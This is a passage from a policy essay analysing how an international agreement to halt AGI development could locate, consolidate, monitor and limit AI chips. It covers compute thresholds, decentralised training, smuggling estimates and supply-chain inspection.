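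The best-known attempt to estimate the requirement is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy. She compared training an AI powerful enough to transform the economy with the computation that brains have done. Her colleague Joseph Carlsmith had estimated that about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is probably enough to match a human brain, with a plausible range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Thirty years of learning lasts about 10⁹ seconds, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP. At the other extreme, Cotra put the computation of all nervous systems over the course of evolution at about 10⁴¹ FLOP. The range covers 17 orders of magnitude, though she gave little weight to either extreme and assumed the algorithms of 2020.

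The lower figure, 10²⁴ FLOP, happens to be MIRI's prohibition limit. Developers have passed it many times without clearly producing AGI, so it was not enough with the methods they used. It could still be enough with better methods, since humans learn with about that much computation. But a child starts with a brain that evolution has shaped, and it is unclear how much of that shaping an AI developer would have to reproduce.

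The next table shows what different answers would mean for a ban, assuming an actor has one year and 20 million H100-equivalents exist.

| Compute that AGI takes | H100s needed for one year | Share of the world's stock |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 32 | 0.00016% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 3,200 | 0.016% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 16,000 | 0.08% |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 320,000 | 1.6% |
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 32 million | 160% |

If AGI takes 10³⁰ FLOP, nobody can build it in a year with the world's 2025 stock of chips, and governments only have to worry about future production. If it takes 10²⁸, they have to control the large data centres, which are hard to hide, and can largely ignore smaller ones. If it takes 10²⁴, they have to find almost every cluster, including ones that fit in a cupboard. MIRI designed its limits for something close to this last case.

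How strict the limits should be depends on how one weighs two possible mistakes. Limits that are too strict would make many universities and small companies move their chips into monitored facilities needlessly, while limits that are too loose might let somebody build the system that the agreement was supposed to prevent. Scher and colleagues think the second mistake is so much worse that the limits should be conservative. That follows from their view of the danger, but someone who considers catastrophe unlikely, or who thinks AGI would take several orders of magnitude more compute, would reasonably choose much higher, less intrusive limits.

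### Where AI chips end and ordinary computers begin

In 2021 a critic of the idea of melting GPUs described the choice of how many computers to destroy as a curve. Destroying every computer would suspend AGI development indefinitely, and destroying none would not slow it at all. In between, destroying more computers delays AGI longer but does more damage to the economy, because people use computers to organise supply chains, work and play games.

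The objection is right about the two ends, but the curve is far from even. Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate the movement of proteins, gives an idea of its shape. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calculates that at the project's peak, about 280,000 GPUs provided 94% of its computing power, while 4.8 million ordinary processors (CPUs) provided the remaining 6%. On average, one GPU provided as much computing power as about 270 CPUs. All the CPUs together were roughly as fast as 150 H100s running at their rated 16-bit speed.

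Protein simulation differs from AI training, and Kryś and colleagues warn against translating the figures directly. A modern server processor is also much faster than the average volunteer's home computer. Still, taking away nearly five million people's processors would have removed only about as much computing power as confiscating one small cluster. Removing AI chips from data centres would delay AGI a great deal at limited economic cost, while going on to confiscate ordinary processors would add very little delay at enormous cost.

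Gaming cards are the difficult case because they are also GPUs. If an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, the registration limit corresponds to 48 to 160 PCs. No household comes near that, and Scher and colleagues note that a few old gaming consoles would not cross the limit. But their definition treats chips in the same place as one cluster, so read literally, it might require a university computer room or a gaming arena to register. The draft leaves such details to annexes that would still have to be written.

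Phones are easier to deal with because each has far too little computing capacity to matter, even though many contain a small neural-network processor that meets the draft's definition of an AI chip. Some factories make both AI chips and phone chips, so inspectors there would need to tell the two apart. Scher and colleagues think this is easy at present, because AI chips have a large amount of very fast memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, although designs would change over time.

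Counting capacity instead of naming products prevents designers from escaping the rules by calling an AI chip something else, but it also covers machines that have nothing to do with AI. Scher and colleagues would require every supercomputer to be registered, including those that forecast the weather. Intelligence agencies and armed forces also have data centres above the limit that they would not want foreigners to inspect. The draft allows less intrusive monitoring of these sites, though Scher and colleagues admit that treating them differently could make the agreement look unfair.

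Monitoring also weakens the 2021 objection. The critic assumed that a computer is either destroyed or free for any use, but MIRI's draft lets registered machines continue permitted work, so the economy loses much less for the same delay. The objection still applies fully to general removal.

Another critic asked in 2021 whether the plan was to destroy every computer faster than 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and what would then happen to projects that combine many smaller machines. One H100 is rated at almost exactly that speed for 16-bit arithmetic. A limit on the speed of single machines would not stop such projects, because a training run can use thousands of machines that are each below the limit.

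### Many small sites instead of one data centre

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two ways of training a model in many places. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates several data centres of its own. Leading laboratories already do this, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and Google with Gemini 1.5, mainly because it is easier to get a moderate amount of power in several places than several gigawatts in one. In decentralised training, volunteers or small companies contribute chips over the internet, and no central organisation is in charge of all of them.

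Both usually rely on data parallelism, in which each site trains its own copy of the model on a different part of the data. Normally the sites exchange their results after every batch (a portion of the training data), so that all copies stay identical. This takes very little time inside a data centre but is far too slow over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, and a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Each exchange would take about eight days, and training needs about 235,000 of them, so the run would last about 5,000 years.

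DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, reduces the number of exchanges:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for many steps, up to 500 in the original experiments.
3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved from the common starting point, and sends only this difference.
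4. The sites combine the differences into one update of the shared model.
5. Every site takes the updated model as its new starting point, and the procedure begins again.

With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites need about 500 times less communication, and Douillard and colleagues found only a small loss in performance. Later methods reduce the bandwidth needed even further by rounding the differences to 8 or even 4 bits, sending only the most important ones, or exchanging one part of the model while the sites keep training the rest.

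Some developers split the model itself among the sites, so that no participant has to hold all of it. Pluralis Research, a decentralised training company, has trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way. Training by trial and error with rewards is also well suited to slow connections, because most of the work is generating attempts, which machines can do separately with a slightly outdated copy of the model. The company Prime Intellect trained its model INTELLECT-2 with this method, using more than 800 participating machines.

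DiLoCo becomes less efficient as the number of sites increases. The copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, and combining them loses part of what each has learned. Going from one site to eight means a developer needs 1.5 times as much compute for the same result. Epoch extends this to larger numbers by assuming that every further eightfold increase multiplies the compute needed by another 1.5. Since 10,000 is about 8 to the power of 4.4, training across 10,000 sites would take about 1.5 to the power of 4.4, or six, times as much compute as training at one. Epoch calls this a naive estimate, and nobody has tested it at anything like that scale.

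If it is right, matching a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in one data centre would take 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP across 10,000 sites. The hardware needed would rise from 16,000 H100s for a year to about 96,000, which is roughly 0.5% of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025. Distributed training therefore requires more hardware, but it also makes scattered chips useful, which weakens the argument that a ban can safely leave small numbers of chips in many places.

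The largest training runs over the internet so far are small. Epoch lists three that took between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used for the largest models of 2025. MIRI's draft would have required approval for all three but banned none of them for their size. One of the runs produced Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, which has 10 billion parameters. Its participants trained separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent seven minutes exchanging results.

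*Covenant-72B* (March 2026) went considerably further, describing a model with 72 billion parameters trained over ordinary internet connections by participants who needed nobody's permission to join. In tests, the model was broadly competitive with models of similar size trained on central clusters, including Meta's LLaMA models. This is good evidence that slow connections need not ruin a model of that size. It is much weaker evidence about frontier models, because the models in the comparison were far behind the best ones of 2026.

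Epoch expects connection speed to limit decentralised training less than the supply of chips. The largest active decentralised network it found at the end of 2025 achieved 9 × 10¹⁷ useful FLOP per second, equal to about 900 H100s. The largest AI data centres could reach about 300 times as much. Decentralised runs had been growing about twentyfold a year, against fivefold for the largest runs overall, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued.

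Epoch doubts that the faster trend can last that long. Folding@home at its peak could have completed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, similar to the amount used to train the leading models of the GPT-4 generation. Bitcoin mining machines cost about $30 billion in total, and the same money spent on AI could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But Bitcoin pays its participants, and its specialised machines cannot train AI, so the comparison only shows how much investment a decentralised network might attract. Epoch concludes that decentralised training projects are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade, although they may not be very far behind.

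*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps growing, large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. It also cites a critic, Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of the world's distributed computing infrastructure, which he considers unrealistic at best.

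The figures from Folding@home suggest that an arbitrary collection of computers is far from able to replace a cluster of AI chips, so Mueller's argument is not decisive. Kryś and colleagues also point out that reducing communication does not reduce the compute required. Somebody still has to obtain tens of thousands of powerful chips, wherever they put them. But a ban enforced only by looking for very large buildings would indeed become obsolete, probably less because of volunteers than because a government or large company that already owns several medium-sized data centres can connect them much more easily than a stranger can recruit thousands of participants.

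Europe could use such pooling for an ordinary, legal purpose. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, puts Europe's operating capacity at about 123,000 H100-equivalents at the beginning of 2026, divided among clusters that are individually too small to train leading models. Distributed training could combine them. At 50% utilisation, the combined chips could finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about seven weeks if no efficiency were lost to the distance between sites, or about ten weeks with the loss that Epoch gives for eight sites. The estimate of Europe's capacity may be low, because the study's figure for the United States, only about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, is hard to reconcile with Epoch's world total unless RAND's count is much narrower.

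*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), written for MIRI, concludes that regulators can no longer assume frontier-scale training needs one large data centre. It recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and limits on the memory and compute of clusters.

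## Finding existing chips and removing or monitoring them

Most of the world's AI chips would be easy to find, because a few large companies own them and keep them in very large data centers. The rest are harder to find, and a secret project would need only a small fraction of them.

### Who owns the chips and where they are

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone holds about a quarter of the capacity sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three quarters of Google's share consists of its own TPUs. The companies that own chips are often not the ones that train models on them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent most of it from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A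 government could therefore register the chips behind most leading American models by dealing with a handful of owners.

The other 29% of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents is 5.8 million, enough for about 360 training runs of the size calculated earlier, each of which takes 16,000 H100s for a year. Some of this capacity belongs to well-known owners such as SpaceX and the large Chinese technology companies, but Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the rest. Most of the chips whose owners are poorly known come from Nvidia. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the five largest buyers account for only a little over half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and sales to everyone else grew faster in the quarter ending January 2026. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that researchers had overcounted the unidentified owners' chips by about a million H100-equivalents, more than sixty times the number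 a secret project would need.

The chips are also concentrated geographically. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs records and domestic production data that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. About 18% is in other countries, so a deal between only the United States and China would miss more capacity than China has. An older Epoch AI count of GPU clusters, from May 2025, gave the United States about three quarters and China 15%. The two datasets measure different things, so China's share has not necessarily fallen.

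Chinese companies also use many chips outside China. The ChinaTalk newsletter's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026 was in foreign data centres that rent it out, particularly in Southeast Asia. Inspectors in China would never see these machines, so the countries that host them would have to declare them.

Nobody knows exactly how many chips are in small clusters. Scher and colleagues assume a Pareto distribution, in which a few clusters are enormous and many are small, and fit it to the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). On this assumption, inspectors who start with the largest clusters would register most chips within days, but not most clusters. This is plausible, but a dataset of supercomputers is a weak basis for estimating how many groups of 20 or 50 chips are in offices and laboratories.

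### The search, step by step

MIRI's draft agreement first requires everyone who owns a cluster above the registration limit to declare it to their own government. The government then gives the agreement's international inspectorate a register of the chips, with their location, type, number, network connections and, where available, serial numbers. It updates the register at least every 90 days. An honest owner can declare 20 chips as easily as 100,000, so declaration works at every size above the limit. It gives inspectors a list to compare with other evidence, but it does not detect dishonest owners by itself.

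Sales records are the most obvious check on buyers' declarations. Authorities would collect several years of records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, then look for buyers who have not declared what they bought. Scher and colleagues consider these records very useful in a domestic search for clusters of 1,000 H100-equivalents or more, but only somewhat useful for smaller ones. They expect that even classified government programmes bought their chips through channels that investigators can trace at some point.

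Two recent cases suggest that company records are good leads, but that someone still has to check where the chips are. The Singaporean cloud provider Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Comparing the two figures revealed a gap of about 50,000 chips but not where those chips were, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none were smuggled. In the other case, American prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, one of the companies whose records MIRI would use, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent servers on to China. If the accusation is true, the sales records listed a buyer that did not keep the chips.

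Satellite and aerial images help find the largest sites. A data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents usually has a large footprint and an electrical substation, and gives off a lot of heat. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites down to about this size, but that images are only somewhat useful for finding sites with 1,000. Public researchers have not got that far, and in early 2026 Epoch AI's map of large data centres covered only a minority of the world's stock. Intelligence agencies have better images and many other sources, so they should find considerably more, but it is unclear how much more.

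A data centre's electricity use depends on how many chips it has. One H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a whole data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips alone. A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 140 megawatts, one with 10,000 about 14, and one with 1,000 about 1.4. The power lines that supply the largest sites are easily visible in satellite images, and burying them would be a large and visible construction project. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use comparable amounts of power, to check that nobody has turned them into data centres. A 1.4-megawatt site would hardly stand out among ordinary factories and office blocks. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the same computing capacity will become harder to spot over time.

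Inspections can confirm or rule out suspicions raised by other methods. A data centre is easy to recognise from inside, and Scher and colleagues rate inspections as very useful for facilities with as few as about 100 H100-equivalents. But there are many buildings to inspect. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Visiting them all within 120 days would mean about 45 a day. Many presumably have few AI chips, but inspectors would have to check. Interviews with researchers, equipment vendors and the technicians who install cooling systems could help inspectors decide where to go first.

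Compensation is meant for small owners, who are hard to find but may come forward if they are paid. Governments could buy their chips, or let them keep ownership while the chips move to a monitored site, perhaps with subsidised electricity. Governments would also buy broken chips at a reduced price to prevent anyone from secretly repairing and using them. Scher and colleagues rate such programmes as very useful for clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents. At 2025 prices, a million H100-equivalents would cost about $31 billion, less than a third of the roughly $110 billion that Microsoft alone invested in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle.

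Police could also watch the black market and pose as buyers or sellers of unregistered chips. Chip makers could add location tracking to firmware (the basic software built into a chip) and bundle it with security updates. But owners could decline the update, and current chips are probably not secure against a determined government. The tracking would therefore mainly help against individuals.

Whistleblowers may be the most important means of exposing a secret government project. The chance of exposure this way depends less on the size of the cluster than on how many people know about it, and even a carefully compartmentalised project needs many people. If 200 people knew enough to expose it and each had an independent 1% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would come forward is about 87%. If the government chose loyal staff and cut each person's chance to 0.1%, this would fall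 to about 18%.

### Searching at home and checking a rival

A government searching its own territory can demand sales ledgers, question employees and enter buildings. A foreign rival needs that government's permission for most of this, and must also consider that the government itself may be hiding chips. Scher and colleagues therefore rate the methods separately for domestic and foreign searches. The table gives the cluster sizes, in H100-equivalents, for which they consider each method very useful. "None" means that they consider the method at most somewhat useful.

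| Method | State searching its own territory | Rivals checking that state |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory declaration | 16 and above | 16 and above |
| Sales records | 1,000 and above | 16 and above |
| Satellite and aerial images | 10,000 and above | 10,000 and above |
| Electricity use | None | 10,000 and above |
| Inspections | 100 and above | 100 and above |
| Interviews and human intelligence | 100 and above | None |
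| Storage and compensation | 16 to 100 | None |
| Sting operations | 16 to 100 | None |
| Black-market monitoring | 16 to 100 | 16 to 10,000 |
| Firmware tracking | None | None |
| Whistleblowers | None | 16 and above |

These ratings are judgements, and some seem to overstate what a foreign rival could find. For finding a cluster of 16 chips, sales records are rated only somewhat useful to a government that has all the records, but more useful to foreigners who may see only samples, which is hard to explain. A declaration also helps little if a state omits its secret project. Scher and colleagues are more cautious in their overall assessment. They think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect searches for sites with fewer than 100 to become quite difficult.

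A site with 16,000 H100s would draw about 22 megawatts, which satell
images and electricity data could probably detect. If the same project were split across eight sites, it would need about 24,000 H100s, or 3,000 per site, because of the efficiency loss described earlier. Each site would then draw about 4 megawatts, and it is uncertain whether a site that size would be detected. A rival therefore could not rule out a hidden project of this size from images alone, and would also need informants and the right to inspect suspicious sites at short notice.

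### What smuggling reveals about the search

Chips smuggled into China are a real-world test of how well outsiders can track hardware. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022, and journalists, prosecutors and researchers have tried to find out how many got through. Scher and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million H100s. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, extrapolated from known cases for 2024 alone. Its median estimate was about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS 2025).

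Epoch AI published a more detailed estimate in April 2026. Its researchers approached the total from two sides:

- On the export side, they added up alleged diversions, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody had noticed. This gave a median of about 530,000.
- On the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of sellers by the volume each might handle in a year, and added chips that buyers import without a middleman. This gave about 700,000.

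The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This was about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. An earlier estimate by Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, was 452,000. The two estimates support each other only weakly, because Zakaria started from the think tank's number and Epoch AI borrowed much of the think tank's method for the Chinese side. The researchers also assume that about 25% of smuggling is detected, which is mostly a guess, based partly on investigators detecting roughly that share of tax evasion.

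Even so, the median estimate of smuggled chips would be enough for about 41 year-long runs on 16,000 H100s each, the lower end for about 18 and the upper end for 100. No plausible correction to the estimate would bring smuggling below what one project needs.

This does not show that anybody in China has a secret AGI cluster. Reporters found nearly a hundred shops claiming to sell restricted chips. Typical orders from one vendor were for 200 or 300 chips, and another had a single order for 2,000. Chips sold this way would mostly end up in clusters that are hard to find but too small to train a leading model on their own. The two largest cases, the alleged Supermicro diversion and the missing Megaspeed chips, are more worrying. They account for about 250,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the export-side table, and it is unclear who has these chips now.

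The Chinese government could also find out more than the foreign observers who made these estimates. Selling restricted chips is not illegal in China, so if the government joined the agreement and searched in good faith, it could question the sellers and probably locate a large part of the stock. But the United States could not confirm the result by comparing totals, because the interval in Epoch AI's estimate is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, about 80 times the size of the project that American inspectors would be trying to rule out.

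China would have a similar problem with the United States, made worse in one respect by the larger American stock. If 72% of 20 million H100-equivalents are in America, a project with 16,000 would use about 0.1% of that stock. Chinese inspectors would have to account for the other 99.9% very accurately to notice that those chips were missing.

Public records reveal some shipments that companies conceal. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes as consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Such comparisons show roughly how much hardware crossed a border, but not which building it went to. Tracing particular shipments has uncovered much less. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted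 Nvidia AI chips are sold*, C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and found $13.4 million of Nvidia hardware routed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It counted only shipments whose records explicitly mentioned the chips.

Finished models may also contain evidence of which chips their developers used. ChinaTalk describes an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggesting that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories carry traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which those laboratories can only rent or smuggle. If the method is sound, it could reveal hardware that no inspector has seen, but only after training has finished and the model has been released. The operators of a secret AGI project would have little reason to release theirs.

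Governments may know much more than they publish. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* expresses the hope that the United States secretly has a credible estimate of Chinese compute, but argues that the country cannot know how China uses this compute unless sellers must identify their customers. An agreement whose members distrust each other needs a firmer basis than hope, so Scher and colleagues want governments to start gathering this intelligence before an agreement takes effect.

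### Consolidation

Once authorities have found a cluster, they have to bring it under supervision. MIRI's draft treaty gives governments 120 days to locate, inventory and consolidate every cluster above the registration limit. The detailed plan in its appendix is slower:

| Clusters above | Monitoring begins by | Time such a cluster needs to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
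| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

The two-year deadline for the smallest clusters contradicts the 120 days in the treaty text, but it seems more realistic because these clusters are so hard to find. Each deadline in the schedule falls at about the time when the smallest clusters in its group could complete a prohibited training run. Larger clusters in the same group could exceed the limit by more. For example, a cluster with just under 10,000 H100s would have until day 10 and could reach almost 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly nine times the limit. That would be a serious violation, but less than 2% of the largest training run of 2025.

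Large data centres can stay where they are, in private hands, if inspectors can secure and monitor them. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would move into shared facilities, and their owners would connect to them over the internet, as cloud customers do. An inspection team should be able to reach each facility within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips anywhere else, and inspectors could watch the transfer.

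Finding the large sites might take only days or weeks, but moving thousands of small clusters could take longer, because the receiving data centres may need new buildings and power connections. In the United States, the government could also use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes if it compensates the owner. Lawsuits over the price might well continue long after day 120, but they need not delay the transfer.

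Governments would also make "reasonable efforts" to notice anyone building a larger cluster by buying chips from owners below the registration limit. Scher and colleagues do not expect many chips to be left outside the registered clusters. The Chinese grey market is some reason to doubt this, since many sellers there handled dozens of chips a month.

### Destroying chips or letting them run

Once the chips are consolidated, governments could destroy them, switch them off, or let them run permitted work under supervision. Destruction is the easiest to verify because inspectors can watch it happen, certify it, and never have to check those chips again. A running chip needs monitoring for as long as it works, so somebody has to pay for the inspectors and trust their findings every year.

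Letting chips run keeps existing AI in use and gives countries a reason to join the agreement, because members can keep and buy chips that outsiders cannot. It also avoids the cost of replacing the chips later. At the 2025 price of an H100, 20 million H100-equivalents would cost roughly $600 billion. The actual stock is probably worth less, since newer chips provide the same capacity more cheaply and older ones wear out within a few years, but removing the chips would still mean asking companies to give up an enormous investment. The main argument against letting them run is that a state that later broke the agreement would already have working hardware.

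If inspectors destroy every chip they find, any hidden chips give their owner a greater advantage once nobody else has any. Removing all chips therefore requires a more complete search than supervising them jointly. Even under MIRI's draft, owners may not destroy chips on their own, because other countries could not tell whether missing chips had been destroyed or hidden. Broken chips also stay on the register as working chips until inspectors certify their destruction.

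Both approaches have precedents. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared 97 production facilities and have verifiably destroyed most of them, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities that continue to operate. The nuclear case is closer to MIRI's draft, since reactors, like AI chips, have uses that countries are unwilling to give up. As a fallback, the draft requires operators to power down a data centre if inspectors cannot be sure what it is doing. Confirming that a data centre stays off is much simpler than monitoring a running one, and a shutdown is easier to reverse than destruction.

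### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors at an operating data centre mainly have to distinguish running existing models, which the draft permits, from training new ones. Scher and colleagues propose combining several methods, because each provides only partial evidence.

Inspectors and cameras can show that the registered chips are still in place and that nobody has rewired them, but not which program the chips are running. Constant monitoring of private facilities is common in other industries. The American nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, and the IAEA uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals around the world. But nuclear inspectors can measure uranium directly, whereas a finished computation leaves behind only records and perhaps a model.

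Measurements of power, heat and network traffic give some clues about what the chips are running. Power use shows how busy the chips are. Network traffic shows how much data they exchange, which helps distinguish training from inference because training with the usual methods of 2025 needs far more communication between chips. Scher and colleagues think measurements from outside the building would not give reasonable assurance unless combined with cameras, inspectors or mechanisms in the chips.

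Operators would also declare what their chips had computed, and inspectors would repeat some of this work to check the results. Smaller violations would take many more checks to catch. Suppose a data centre with 100,000 H100s divides its year into jobs of equal size, and inspectors pick jobs at random. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 16% of the year's computation, so 17 checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false declaration. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the prohibition limit, would use only about 0.03%, and inspectors would need more than 9,000 checks for the same chance. Re-running jobs is therefore a strong safeguard against another training run on the scale of 2025's largest, but an inefficient way to enforce MIRI's much lower limit in a very large data centre. It also works only if the declarations cover everything the chips did, so the draft requires inspectors to verify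 total chip use as well.

Physical limits on the links between chips would prevent some violations instead of detecting them. Chips connected by slow cables can still run existing models but cannot exchange data fast enough for ordinary training. Inspectors can check a cable much more easily than a program. But the method is less reliable than it would have been a few years ago, because DiLoCo and similar techniques have greatly reduced the communication that training needs. Tighter limits could compensate, but they would also slow legitimate use of the largest models, which have to run on several chips at once. Inspectors could also limit the chips' speed or numerical precision, with similar drawbacks.

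Mechanisms built into the chips could eventually replace much of this. A chip might report its location, record what kind of work it does, or stop working if its owner refuses inspection. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers estimated in 2024 that it would take two to five years to develop versions secure against a capable state that wants to avoid getting caught, and that less secure ones could be ready within months. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and still considered two to five years the best estimate. Fitting the mechanisms to existing chips might then take another one or two years if authorities already knew where the chips were, while replacing the stock with new chips might take four. Governments would therefore have to rely on inspectors and consolidated sites for at least three years, and possibly for most of a decade.

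All of these methods are better at detecting the training of a new model than at detecting dangerous use of an old one. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance superintelligence research much through inference alone, so inspectors did not need to examine every answer a model gave. That judgement becomes less reliable with each generation of models. Inference is also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If an agreement came so late that inspectors had to judge the content of inference, they might not be able to do so reliably at an acceptable cost. In that case, the chips would have to be switched off.

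## Stopping new chips from being made or delivered

A complete register of the world's AI chips would be out of date within hours if manufacturers kept selling new ones without supervision. At the growth rate Epoch AI measured, total sales reached about 40 million H100-equivalents by the autumn of 2026 and were rising by roughly 75,000 a day. At that rate, manufacturers sell 16,000 in about five hours, enough for a year-long training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But new chips are easier to control than existing ones, because nearly all of them pass through the same few companies before anyone can hide them.

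### From design to server

An AI chip goes through six main steps:

1. Engineers design the circuits on computers and send the result to a factory as a file. Scher and colleagues write that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of computing capacity at just over 60%, with Google and Amazon making up much of the rest.
2. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, a disc 30 cm across. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of machines that use it.
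3. A fabrication plant repeats the exposure with many different patterns, etching and coating the wafer in between, until it holds dozens of finished processors. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. In 2025 most AI chips came from versions of its five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants could run.
4. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Two or three companies dominate this market.
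5. A packaging plant mounts the processor and the memory on a common base, and technicians test the result.
6. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro build the packaged chips into servers, with network connections, power supplies and cooling.

In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring from fabrication onward, beginning with the processors and the HBM, following both through packaging, testing and server assembly, and also tracking key inputs such as EUV machines. Fabrication is a sensible place to start because it is the first step that produces something inspectors can count. A design is a file, which a thief can copy without anything going missing. By the time the chips reach a server maker, they are finished products small enough to carry in a suitcase.

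The counting would have to be precise. An H100's processor measures 814 square millimetres, so about 60 fit on a wafer. A secret project with 16,000 H100s would need fewer than 300 wafers if every processor worked, or perhaps 400 with ordinary losses. Factories carry wafers in boxes of 25, so 400 wafers would fill 16 boxes.

Inspectors can check the number of processors against the number of memory stacks. An 80 GB H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so 16,000 H100s use 80,000 stacks. Since different companies make the processors and the memory, anyone diverting chips would have to falsify the records of both, as well as those of a packaging plant. The weak point is scrap, because every factory produces some defective chips and an operator could report good chips as defective. Inspectors would therefore also have to watch the rejects being crushed.

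The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 let American and Soviet inspectors monitor former missile factories for thirteen years. They could weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a missile, and x-ray some of them. AI chips can be removed without a lorry, and Scher and colleagues note that it is difficult to tell from the outside what a chip can do. Chip inspectors would therefore have to work inside the plants, as IAEA inspectors do at nuclear facilities. The IAEA publishes guidelines for designing nuclear facilities that are easy to inspect, and chip companies could follow similar ones when they build new factories.

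TSMC's location in Taiwan complicates a treaty with China, which claims Taiwan as its own territory. Taiwan could hardly sign as an equal member. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for chips.

### Why production matters as much as the stock

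Computing capacity from AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. If that rate continued and governments registered every existing chip but ignored production, their register would cover about 30% of the world's capacity after one year, 9% after two and 3% after three. At the slower growth of 2.6-fold that Epoch AI reported for the most recent year, it would cover about 38% after one year and 15% after two.

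Spending on chips has also grown quickly. Nvidia's revenue reached $115.8 billion in the quarter ending in October 2026, up from $57 billion a year earlier, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Computing capacity can grow faster than spending because newer chips do more computation per dollar. By January 2026, the B300, a chip from Nvidia's new Blackwell generation, already made up most of the capacity Nvidia was selling, according to Epoch AI.

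Governments would have to control old chips as well as new ones. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, not on their share of the total. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 will still be enough for 1,250 secret projects when they are a tiny fraction of the world's stock.

### How long existing chips would last

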